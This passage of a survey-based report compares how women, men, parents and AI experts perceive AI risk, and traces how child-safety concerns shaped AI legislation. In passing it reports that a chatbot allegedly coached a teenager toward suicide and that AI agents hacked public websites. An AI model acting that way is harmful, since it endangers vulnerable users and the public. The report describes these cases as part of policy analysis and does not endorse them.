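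They are not quite comparable. Pew asked about the next 20 years and YouGov did not specify a period. YouGov's respondents were also more hopeful overall, at 31% compared with about 23% in Pew's survey. But YouGov's own tables allow the same check within a single poll:

| Age | Expect a positive effect on their own lives |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% |
| 30–44 | 33% |
| 45–64 | 26% |
| 65 and over | 31% |

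The largest difference here is 11 points, which is still less than 17. A realistic mix of ages gives a much smaller figure. Suppose that 15% of parents are under 30, 60% are aged 30 to 44 and 25% are aged 45 to 64. If parents were exactly as hopeful as other people of their age, the share expecting a positive effect would be

$$0.15 \times 37 + 0.60 \times 33 + 0.25 \times 26 \approx 32\%$$

A similar calculation for the other adults, using approximate shares of each age group in the population, gives about 31%. Age would then account for roughly 1 of the 17 points. The effect is small because the youngest adults, few of whom have children, were the most hopeful, and people over 65 were more hopeful than those aged 45 to 64.

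Age may matter more for other questions. In Capita's poll, 27% of parents aged 18 to 33 expected AI to improve their family's economic security, compared with just under 10% of those over 45. Any comparison of parents with other adults on that question would need to adjust for age.

### Income, work and use

Income at first seems a more promising explanation. In YouGov's poll, 25% of people with family incomes below $50,000 expected AI to affect them positively, compared with 33% of those with $50,000 to $100,000 and 44% of those with more than $100,000. That 19-point difference is large enough to explain the whole gap between parents and other adults if all parents were in the top income group and all other adults were in the bottom one.

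American parents are not nearly that rich. In the National Parents Union poll, 30% of parents had household incomes below $50,000 and 29% had $100,000 or more. Among YouGov respondents who gave their income, 42% were in the lower group and 26% in the higher one. Applying YouGov's rates for each income group to these two distributions suggests that income explains about 2 of the 17 points. This estimate is rough, partly because the National Parents Union surveyed only parents with children in public schools.

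Education explains even less, because the share of graduates was about the same in the two polls (37% of the public school parents and 35% of YouGov's respondents), though graduates were 15 points more hopeful than people without degrees. YouGov's figures for mothers, fathers and all parents imply that fathers were slightly under half of the parents who answered the parenting questions, so fathers were not overrepresented.

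Employment could explain more of the gap. Two-thirds of the parents in the National Parents Union poll had full-time jobs, compared with one-third of the adults in YouGov's, many of whom were retired, disabled or unemployed. YouGov's tables do not show whether people with jobs were more hopeful about AI, but if full-time workers were 15 points more likely than others to expect a positive effect, that would account for about 6 of the 17 points. Some of this would overlap with the effect of income, because people with full-time jobs earn more.

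Parents also seem to use AI more. Thirty-nine per cent had asked it for advice on a personal matter, compared with 25% of all adults. Half of parents had used it for health advice and a third to help with homework. As with gender, the direction of the link between AI use and worry is unclear.

Using AI may be part of how having children affects parents' opinions of it. A child with a rash or a difficult algebra assignment gives a parent a reason to try a chatbot, and a useful answer may make the parent more hopeful about AI. In that case, use would be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove a real effect of parenthood. A survey that recorded when people started using AI and when they had children could help separate these possibilities. It would still have to account for selection, since people who expect a good future may be more willing to have children.

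Careless or dishonest answers are another possible cause. They probably narrow gender gaps, but they could widen a gap between parents and others, because parents are a small part of the sample and some people in opt-in panels claim traits they don't have. If 5% of YouGov's respondents (about 55 people) clicked through the survey without reading it and chose a positive answer about AI, and half of them falsely claimed to have children, roughly one in eight of the reported parents would not be parents. The gap among genuine respondents would then be about 12 points instead of 17.

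This scenario is hypothetical and pessimistic, and a considerable gap remains even under it. But some of the largest relative differences between parents and other adults were on the answers that most resemble careless clicking, such as having a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Repeating the comparison on a probability panel would be more useful than running another large opt-in poll.

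### A child's chatbot, society and extinction

A parent who is worried about AI may dislike their daughter's use of a chatbot, expect AI to damage society, or fear that it will kill everyone. We can't infer much about one of these worries from evidence about another.

How much parents worry about their child using AI depends heavily on what the child uses it for. In Pew's survey, about eight in ten parents of teenagers accepted chatbots for searching for information and about six in ten for help with schoolwork, but fewer than a third were comfortable with casual conversation. Emotional support was the only use that most parents rejected, though three in ten low-income parents accepted it, a larger share than among other parents.

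Parents also misjudge how teenagers use AI. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. In the four European countries, 20% of parents thought teenagers used AI for companionship, but only 5% of teenagers reported doing so. Parents there overestimated how many teenagers asked AI for personal advice (33% against 18%) and underestimated how many used it to look up information (39% against 56%). If teenagers answered honestly, part of parents' worry is about a use that is less common than they think.

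Parents in the National Parents Union poll were about twice as likely to say that social media was having a mostly negative effect on their child (37%) as to say so of AI (18%). More than half thought that skill with AI would be essential or very important for their child's career. A parent who thinks so has a reason to let their child use AI even if they worry about it.

Parents' views of AI's effect on society are more negative but still divided. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 41% of European parents expected AI to help society in the short term and 37% expected it to hurt. For the long term, 40% expected it to help and 42% expected it to hurt. The legacy hypothesis from climate research would predict this small shift if parents are thinking about the world their children will inherit. But the study did not include adults without children, who might show the same shift.

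The assumption that parents worry more about AI than other adults is perhaps most natural when the worry is about catastrophe. In September 2026, after a series of public warnings from people in the AI industry, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described how Molly Kinder read about human extinction just after dropping her children off at school. Kinder, who had left a Washington think tank to start an organisation on AI and jobs, knew the subject professionally, but she told CNN, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

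Her account fits the experiments in which reminding parents of their role made them more cautious. It cannot show that parents fear extinction more than other people do, because nobody interviewed a comparable group of childless adults. But it may help explain how parents come to fear extinction, since reading a warning at the school gate also reminds them that they are parents.

Few polls, if any, have published a comparison of parents and other adults on extinction or on the pace of AI. The surveys on these subjects mostly report all adults together or divide them in other ways:

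- In September 2026 Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.
- Jain reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, though far more thought it likely to cause extinction.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) breaks down its AI results by party, age and frequency of AI use, but not by parenthood.
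- In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. These figures are for all adults.

YouGov already has the data for one such comparison. The people who answered its question about their own lives also said how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Eighteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov compared parents with other adults on other questions, but its published tables break down the answers on extinction only by gender, age, race, education, party, vote, income and region, not by parenthood.

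With about 220 parents, such a table would reveal only a difference of around 10 points or more. Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults could reveal a smaller one. If a fifth of those adults were parents, the margin of error for the gap between parents and others would be about 4 points, small enough to detect a difference the size of the gender gap on whether AI will harm society. Pew also asked those adults whether AI was advancing too quickly.

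The February survey and YouGov's comparison both came before the September warnings, so even a precise answer from February would not reflect any change in parents' views since then. Parents who were hopeful about their own use of AI in the spring may have reacted differently once the news was about their children's survival.

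## Do AI experts and policymakers share the public's concerns?

The people who build, study and regulate AI may differ from the public in their demographics, their opinions or both. Descriptive representation is political scientists' term for how closely a decision-making group resembles the public in traits such as gender or parenthood. A group that resembles the public in these ways may still disagree with it, and a group of childless men may share mothers' concerns.

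### Women's share of AI jobs

Women make up about 28% of the people in the United States who publish AI research or create AI models and data sets, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report*. Across the 21 countries counted, which do not include China, the share in 2025 ranged from about 18% in Japan to 32% in Saudi Arabia, and in almost every country it had barely changed since 2010.

LinkedIn profiles suggest faster change. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that women were 29.4% of the members who listed AI engineering skills in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018. Some of the rise may come from women listing skills they already had. According to The Hitavada's *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women* (2026), UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, reports that women make up a similar 30% of AI professionals worldwide but hold only 16% of AI research roles. The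 16% figure is presumably based on a narrower definition of a researcher than the AI Index uses.

Women's share is lower in senior posts. The figures below for new hires and top executives come from LinkedIn. The figure for heads of AI comes from *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (Bowman, 2026). Fortune (2025) reports the figure for boards, from a study of 140 of California's best-funded AI companies.

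| | Women's share |
|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors, United States, 2025 | 28% |
| New hires in AI jobs, United States, 2025 | 26% |
| Heads of AI | 20% |
| Board seats at private AI companies, California | 15% |
| Top executives in AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% |

The 13% partly reflects how few women lead companies of any kind. According to The Persistent, women's share in LinkedIn's data is around 15 percentage points lower in top executive posts than in junior ones, nearly 10 points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and around 5 points lower at AI companies than elsewhere. If these differences simply add up, the first accounts for half of the shortfall.

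Legislators are no closer to gender parity than researchers are. Women held about 28% of the seats in the US Congress that took office in January 2025.

None of these counts includes staff at AI safety organisations or government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The 2022 survey of the effective altruism community is a rough substitute, since the movement has funded and staffed much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. About three in ten respondents were women, but most people in the movement do not work on AI.

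Parenthood is harder to trace than gender, because the same counts do not record whether people have children. Even Pew Research Center's detailed 2025 profile of AI experts lists age, race, education and employer but not parenthood. Forty per cent of those experts were under 30, 39% were aged 30 to 44 and 15% were older. If 5% of the youngest group, 30% to 50% of the middle group and 40% of the oldest had a child under 18, parents of under-18s would make up 20% to 28% of the experts, compared with about a fifth of the adults in YouGov's poll. These rates are guesses, but they show that a young profession does not necessarily have unusually few such parents, since the public includes many people whose children have grown up.

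### How Pew found its experts

Pew's researchers listed everyone living in the United States who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the main research meetings, to trade fairs and a conference on fairness and accountability. The list had 8,377 names, and the researchers found email addresses for 7,933. The first invitations brought few replies, so Pew began offering a $25 gift card. In total, 1,013 people answered, or 12%.

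Two-thirds of the experts Pew surveyed worked at colleges or universities and 21% at private companies. Only 4% worked for nonprofit organisations and 2% for government, which is about 20 officials. The survey therefore provides useful evidence about academics, much less about companies, and almost none about regulators. Pew did not weight the answers, because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the whole field. Experts who are enthusiastic about AI may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire.

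Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 members of its probability panel in August 2024.

| | Women, public | Men, public | Women, experts | Men, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the country positively over 20 years | 12% | 22% | 36% | 63% |
| Expect AI to affect it negatively | 37% | 32% | 23% | 12% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 7% | 15% | 30% | 53% |
| Are more concerned than excited | 55% | 46% | 24% | 11% |
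| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 18% | 31% | 64% | 81% |
| Think they will one day trust AI with important decisions | 9% | 18% | 30% | 58% |

In every row, women and men differ more among experts than among the public. The raw figures exaggerate this contrast because percentages near 50% leave more room for a gap than percentages near 10%. Converting them to effect sizes, assuming views follow a bell curve, removes most of the exaggeration. The gender difference in positive expectations is then about 0.7 standard deviations among experts and 0.4 among the public, and the difference in negative expectations is about 0.4 and 0.1. Only around 210 of the experts were women, but in a random sample the margin of error for the experts' 27-point gap in positive expectations would still be only about 7 points.

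Women and men trained in AI evidently still disagree, though some of the gap may arise because they specialise in different areas. If the women in the sample were more likely to study fairness and the men more likely to build products, their work would give them different views of what AI does. Pew's comparison of women and men does not adjust for field or employer.

Even women experts were more hopeful than men in the general public (36% to 22%). Opinion about AI differs more by expertise than by gender, though the cause may be whatever leads people to become experts rather than expertise itself.

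### Would more women bring experts closer to the public?

Among experts, 56% expected AI to affect the country positively, compared with 17% of the public. Male experts were much more hopeful than female ones, so the shortage of women among experts might seem to explain the gap with the public.

The size of that shortage follows from the published percentages. If *m* is the share of men among the experts and everyone else answered as the women did, then

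$$63m + 36(1-m) = 56 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{20}{27} \approx 0.74$$

Pew's appendix confirms that 74% of the experts were men. Only 21% were women, and the remaining 5% described their gender in another way or gave no answer. The equation still works because that 5% must have been roughly as hopeful as the women, as far as one can tell from rounded figures.

If the field had equal numbers of women and men, about 50% of experts would be hopeful, the average of 63% for men and 36% for women. That would close 6 or 7 points, or about a sixth, of the 39-point gap with the public. If all experts were women and answered like those in the survey, the hopeful share would still be twice the public's.

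The experts' gender composition explains even less of the gap in pessimism, which is closer to perceived risk. Fifteen per cent of experts and 35% of the public expected AI to have a negative effect. If half the experts were women, their figure would rise to between 17% and 18%, closing about an eighth of the gap.

This calculation assumes that women who joined the field would think like the women already in it. They might be more sceptical, since the field has so far attracted women who were willing to work on AI. Suppose instead that men were half of all experts, that the women and others now in the field were 26%, and that the other 24% were newcomers with the views of women in general. The hopeful share would be

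$$0.50 \times 63 + 0.26 \times 36 + 0.24 \times 12 \approx 44\%$$

which is still far above 17%.

Working for an AI company does not explain the difference either, since 55% of the experts at universities expected a positive effect, compared with 63% of those in private companies. Employer mattered more for trust. Sixty per cent of the university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts. University researchers are not entirely disinterested, because their grants and reputations also depend on AI being important.

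Selection probably explains much of the difference, since people who expect little good from AI have less reason to make a career of it. Experts also seem to get more out of the technology. Among chatbot users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. According to Stanford's Clayman Institute, Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies bias in search engines and other technologies, argues that people who write code, most of them men, overrate AI because it is particularly good at coding. This is plausible, but male experts were also more hopeful than female experts about AI's effect on medical care (89% against 72%) and schools (68% against 42%), which have little to do with writing software.

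Experts may also weigh the same risks differently from the public. In the study by Brauner and colleagues, academics thought the developments described were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In judging whether a development would be good or bad overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, while the academics gave it about a third as much. An academic and a layperson could therefore agree on how risky and useful a development was and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

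### Agreement on regulation, disagreement on jobs

Experts share more of the public's concerns than their optimism suggests.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Are highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
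| Expect AI to harm elections | 61% | 50% |
| Think AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

Although experts were positive about AI's overall effect, a majority worried more that the government would do too little to regulate it than that it would do too much. Experts and the public disagreed most about work. Sixty-nine per cent of experts and 21% of the public thought AI would be good for the economy, and 74% of experts but 17% of the public thought it was extremely or very likely to make people more productive.

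Recruiting more women into AI might not narrow the gap between experts and the public over job losses, the concern on which they differ most. Women experts were much more worried than men about bias, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, but similarly worried about job losses. In the Maryland poll of the general public, by contrast, the gender gap was widest on jobs, and there was no gap on misinformation. If new women recruits shared the views of women already in AI, they would add most to experts' concern about bias and data, and least to their concern about jobs.

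The expert survey ended in October 2024. Since then, AI has become far more capable and the public has grown more negative about it, so experts might have changed their minds too.

### Whose views do AI's designers take into account?

Pew also asked experts and the public how well the people who design AI consider different groups' experiences and views. Three-quarters of experts said designers did this at least somewhat well for men, and 44% said so for women. Among the public, 42% said so for men and 27% for women, with about four in ten unsure.

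Half of the male experts thought AI designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the female experts. Female experts were also more likely than male experts to think designers took men's views into account well (86% against 73%). Among the public, 33% of men and 22% of women thought designers took women's views into account well.

A racial group can be well represented among AI experts without being seen as the most influential. Half of the experts surveyed were Asian and 32% were white. Yet 73% of experts thought designers took white adults' views into account, compared with 50% for Asian adults, 27% for Black adults and 25% for Hispanic adults. Senior executives may have more influence than researchers over whose views are considered, or experts may have been thinking of AI's users and training data instead of their own colleagues.

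### Catastrophe and present harms

Many of the best-known people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe are men, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many leading critics of AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions, are women. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a Women's History Month list of women who have shaped AI research and policy. According to the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, the list includes Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in language models, and Emily Bender, who has written about the models' biases and limitations.

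A list limited to women cannot show that they outnumber men among critics of present harms. Counting research paper authors by gender could. The best-known count for language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, is Saif Mohammad's from 2020. He estimated that about 29% of authors in the field were women and compared topics within it, but he did not include fairness, according to *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), so his count does not help here.

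The predominance of men among those who warn of catastrophe does not show that men in AI worry about it more. Suppose that women are 28% of a field and that each is one and a half times as likely as a man to give a public warning. Women's share of the people giving warnings would be

$$\frac{0.28 \times 1.5}{0.28 \times 1.5 + 0.72} \approx 37\%$$

Men would still be in a clear majority, even though the typical woman was more likely to speak out.

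For women to make up half of the critics of present harms, a woman in the same field would have to be about 2.6 times as likely as a man to become one. But the critics may not come from the same field. Noble, for example, comes from information studies. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) found that women were first authors on 23% of 15,337 papers from three language-processing conferences, compared with 37% of papers in library and information science. If critics of bias often come from disciplines with more women, and people who warn of catastrophe often come from computer science, the divide could arise even if women and men within each discipline have the same fears.

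Pew found that women experts were more worried than men about bias and misuse of data. They were also nearly twice as likely to expect AI to harm the country overall, so their concern went beyond those specific harms. The question closest to catastrophe was whether AI would cause major harm to humans, but Pew's account does not break down the answers by gender. It remains unclear whether women in AI fear a catastrophe more than their male colleagues do.

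The split can affect policy even if it has little to do with gender. Kim (2026) argues in *AI's Anti-Woman Problem* that policymakers who are getting serious about AI safety should not neglect bias, particularly against women. If women are more common among people who study bias, a definition of AI safety that excludes bias will also exclude many of the women who work on AI's harms from the discussion. But a law can cover both bias and safety, and many people worry about both.

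### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The public hears about AI mostly from men. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the media, analysed more than 78,000 American news articles about AI. Headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, so women made up about 6% of the people named. Articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often, so women made up about 19% of the experts, which is below their share of American AI researchers but above their share of top executives. A few famous company bosses, whom journalists would name whatever their gender, probably account for much of the gap in headlines.

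This imbalance might make warnings less persuasive. Kahan's team found, in a study of the HPV vaccine, that people are more open to an argument from someone who seems to share their values. Some people who work on catastrophic risk suspect that the public ignores the warnings because most come from white men with technical backgrounds, and they would like a wider range of people to deliver them.

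Surveys have found that women are more likely than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of regulating AI development and of pausing it. That is a good reason to doubt that male messengers have put women off the subject altogether, because we would then expect women to be less receptive to the warnings than men.

The messenger's gender may still matter, though. Women may have been more worried before they heard any warning, and might have been more worried still if women had delivered it. A male engineer could help persuade other men, who are less worried than women, and men might dismiss a woman's warning as excessive caution.

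Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning and attributing it at random to a woman or a man. Messengers of one gender might be more persuasive to everybody, or people might respond better to a messenger of their own gender. About 3,100 participants, half women and half men, would give an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between women's and men's reactions to the messenger's gender. The experiment would need several messengers of each gender, since with only one of each, a difference in voice, manner or fame could be mistaken for an effect of gender.

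## Have these differences affected AI policy?

A difference in perceived risk can change the law only if worried people also want rules, press politicians for them and win. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

### From worry to support for rules

Women are less keen than men to speed AI up. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed American adults in 2024 and found that women were more negative about accelerating AI and agreed more with statements about its dangers. When pollsters asked in 2023 about an open letter proposing a six-month pause, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it, although supporters outnumbered opponents among both sexes.

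However, greater worry does not always mean greater support for regulation. In AIPI's June 2026 poll of likely voters, support depended heavily on what the alternative was.

| | Women | Men | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | 65% | 47% | +18 |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 68% | 58% | +10 |
| Prefer a formal safety review to light-touch oversight | 71% | 65% | +6 |
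| Prefer government-led to company-led standards | 63% | 61% | +2 |
| Prefer required guardrails to a temporary ban | 62% | 70% | −8 |
| Support a formal safety review before release | 61% | 69% | −8 |
| Support government safety testing | 55% | 64% | −9 |
| Support shared international standards | 48% | 62% | −14 |

If the sample were random, the margin of error for these gaps would be about 8 points, so several of them could be due to chance. "Not sure" answers also distort the gaps. For example, 20% of women and 10% of men were unsure about the formal review, but among those with an opinion, 77% of both women and men supported it. Excluding unsure respondents widens the gap in preference for a ban over no regulation, to 87% of women and 69% of men.

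Women were more likely than men to choose rules when the alternative was leaving companies alone. This gap disappeared when pollsters asked about a single proposal and warned that it could give the government too much control. In the question on formal review, pollsters also attributed the idea to White House officials. In the same poll, 64% of women and 49% of men disapproved of President Trump, so some women may have wanted oversight but distrusted the people who would provide it.

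Women and men supported the most drastic policies about equally. Twenty-one per cent of both women and men preferred a temporary ban to guardrails, and 82% of women and 83% of men agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

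The gender gap was also too small to change which side had a majority. If everyone in AIPI's poll had answered as the men did, support for a temporary ban over no regulation would have fallen from 63% to 58%, so a legislator who followed majority opinion would have reached the same position.

The most relevant comparison of mothers and fathers is in a Fox News article, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). It reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement. Women and mothers were more likely than men and fathers to want a slower pace, but the article gives no figures for these groups. Women were also more inclined than men to let the technology industry oversee itself, while men preferred Congress. This finding is hard to reconcile with AIPI's poll, in which 19% of women and 30% of men chose company-led standards.

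In the National Parents Union's spring poll, between 81% and 90% of public school parents wanted the law to require each of five chatbot protections for children, such as parental permission and alerts about dangerous conversations. But only 38% thought federal policy on AI did too little to protect children, while 39% thought it was about right. More parents thought the government did too little about vaping (54%), guns (51%) and social media (44%). Like most polls of parents, this one included no other adults for comparison.

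### From support to political pressure

A few bereaved parents have probably had more influence than the average opinion of parents. In September 2025 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide also testified, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* links this testimony to the committee's later vote for the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

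Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill the month after the hearing. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee approve it in April 2026. Blumenthal thanked them for their "leadership and bravery," according to his office (*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*).

The bill followed the parents' testimony and may have been prompted by it, but Hawley chaired the subcommittee that heard them and had begun investigating Meta's chatbots a month before they testified. He may have invited witnesses to build support for something he already wanted to do. The testimony could still have won over other senators. PYMNTS also suggests that legislators were sensitive to criticism of their failure to restrain social media and wanted to do better with chatbots.

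Bereaved parents can have this kind of influence even if parents in general are not unusually worried about AI. In YouGov's poll, parents were more hopeful about AI than other adults. A legislator may find it very hard to vote against what a grieving mother asks for, even though her testimony is little evidence of what the average parent thinks.

Organised parents also disagree with legislators about what protects children. The National Parents Union has campaigned against a House bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require parental tools and limit addictive design. Its president, Keri Rodrigues, said the bill would let companies write their own rules and prevent states from holding them accountable, according to Vilcarino (2026), in *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*

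There is no good evidence that AI changed how women or parents voted in the November 2026 midterms. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports a survey of about 80,000 voters, large enough to compare many groups, but differences in how groups voted cannot show which issue caused them. American women, for example, were voting more Democratic than men long before chatbots existed.

AI was also a low priority for most voters. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found in July that voters most wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, by a wide margin. In Jain's spring poll, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. If the same share of women did so in November, and AI persuaded a tenth of them to switch from one party to the other, 0.6% of women would have switched, changing the margin between the parties among women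 by 1.2 points. That could matter in a very close race but would be hard to detect in a national poll.

Voters also did not clearly favor either party on AI. In April 2026, 51% thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026).

Data centres are a more likely way for women's concerns to affect their votes. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition to them rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Women were more concerned than men about data centres' environmental impact in the Maryland poll, and more opposed to having one near home in Morgan Stanley's survey. But critics also complain of noise, falling property values and higher electricity bills, so someone can vote against a data centre without considering AI dangerous. Among public school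 parents, 43% favoured having one in their community and 43% opposed it.

### What has become law

Several measures on children and sexual images have passed or advanced since 2025.

| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Signed in May 2025; removal duty in force since May 2026 |
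| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, remind minors to take breaks and avoid showing them sexual images; injured users can sue | Signed in October 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act, United States | Bans AI companions for minors; chatbots must say they are not human; creates crimes for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm involving minors | Approved 22–0 in committee on 30 April 2026; awaiting a full Senate vote in May |
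| Ban on "nudification" apps, European Union | Bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

The GUARD Act had 17 cosponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Civil liberties groups think its language is too broad, as reported in The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

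Other federal bills are further along or cover similar ground. The House overwhelmingly approved a package on children's online safety in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some covering chatbots, while several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would make platforms remove unauthorised deepfakes of any kind, including sexual images.

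Child safety has also affected the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In 2025 Republican senators tried to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. To save the plan, its supporters shortened the period to five years and exempted child-safety laws that did not burden AI too heavily. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the exemption, decided it was too weak, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. This is perhaps the clearest case of concern for children affecting AI policy beyond children's products, although many senators also objected in principle to overriding the states.

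In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not their child-safety protections. Such exceptions are popular. According to a memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, while 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children online. The two questions were worded differently, so the gap does not measure exactly how much mentioning children increases support.

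Congress is still negotiating, and an exception in one plan may not appear in the next. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### Do laws on children and sexual images pass more easily?

About a month before they introduced the GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. The GUARD Act cleared its committee unanimously in six months. But in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites and staff at AI companies had warned of catastrophe, the two senators were still asking for a vote on the other bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

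EU legislators similarly introduced a new rule on sexual images while delaying protections at work. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, explains that the amendment that added the nudification ban to the EU's AI Act also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include software that employers use to hire and manage workers.

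Cross-party appeal may not be the explanation, because bills on child safety and bills on catastrophic risk both have sponsors from both parties. In the summer of 2026, Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced one Senate bill on children and chatbots, and Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted introduced another. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that Democratic and Republican voters were only two to six points apart on its main safety questions. The parties' leaders differ more than their voters do. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, while Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

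Child-safety campaigns also have identifiable victims. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much to help a named, pictured girl as after reading statistics about hunger. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost 1,000 people in 2023, they found no such difference. Even if the effect on donations is unreliable, victims' families can testify, meet senators and sue. No one has yet lost a child to a future catastrophe, and workers who lose their jobs may never know whether AI was the reason.

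A bill's cost to industry may matter more than its subject. California Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions allow a rough test, because he considered a milder and a more demanding bill on each of two subjects.

| | Milder bill | More demanding bill |
|---|---|---|
| Children and chatbots | SB 243: signed in 2025 | AB 1064, which would have barred children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage harm: vetoed in 2025 |
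| Catastrophic risk | SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents: signed in 2025 | SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and created liability for severe harm: vetoed in 2024 |

In these four cases, the governor's decision depended on how demanding the bill was, not on whether it concerned children. He also vetoed SB 7, a 2025 bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Five decisions by one governor are weak evidence, but they show that he was willing to veto a child-safety bill and to sign a bill on catastrophic risk.

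Companies also try to reduce the cost of child-safety laws before they pass. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that exempts some of their main products. Complying with all the laws could still be expensive. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that conflicting rules would complicate compliance. Ambrose, who writes for a think tank sceptical of heavy technology regulation, attributes the rush to a reflex to "protect the children" that accompanies every new technology.

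None of these explanations depends on women and men, or parents and non-parents, perceiving risk differently. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 when more than two-thirds of its members were men. Women and girls are the main victims of sexual deepfakes, but men can want to ban such deepfakes without fearing that they will become victims themselves.

### Do women and parents in office legislate differently?

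Research on other policies suggests that the gender of officeholders sometimes matters. The strongest evidence comes from India, where the constitution reserves a third of village council leadership posts for women. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied West Bengal and Rajasthan, where officials chose the villages effectively at random, so councils with and without reserved posts were otherwise alike. Women leaders invested more in what local women had asked for, which in both states included drinking water. They also invested more in roads in West Bengal, where women had asked for them, but less in Rajasthan, where men cared more about roads than women did.

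In American cities, by contrast, Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko (2014) found that the mayor's gender had no significant effect on the size of local government, the composition of its spending or crime rates. They compared cities where a woman had narrowly won the race for mayor against a man with cities where a woman had narrowly lost to a man. Close results make the two groups of cities similar, much as random selection does. The lack of effect may be because mayors have less freedom than Indian village leaders, or because American women and men want more similar things from their cities.

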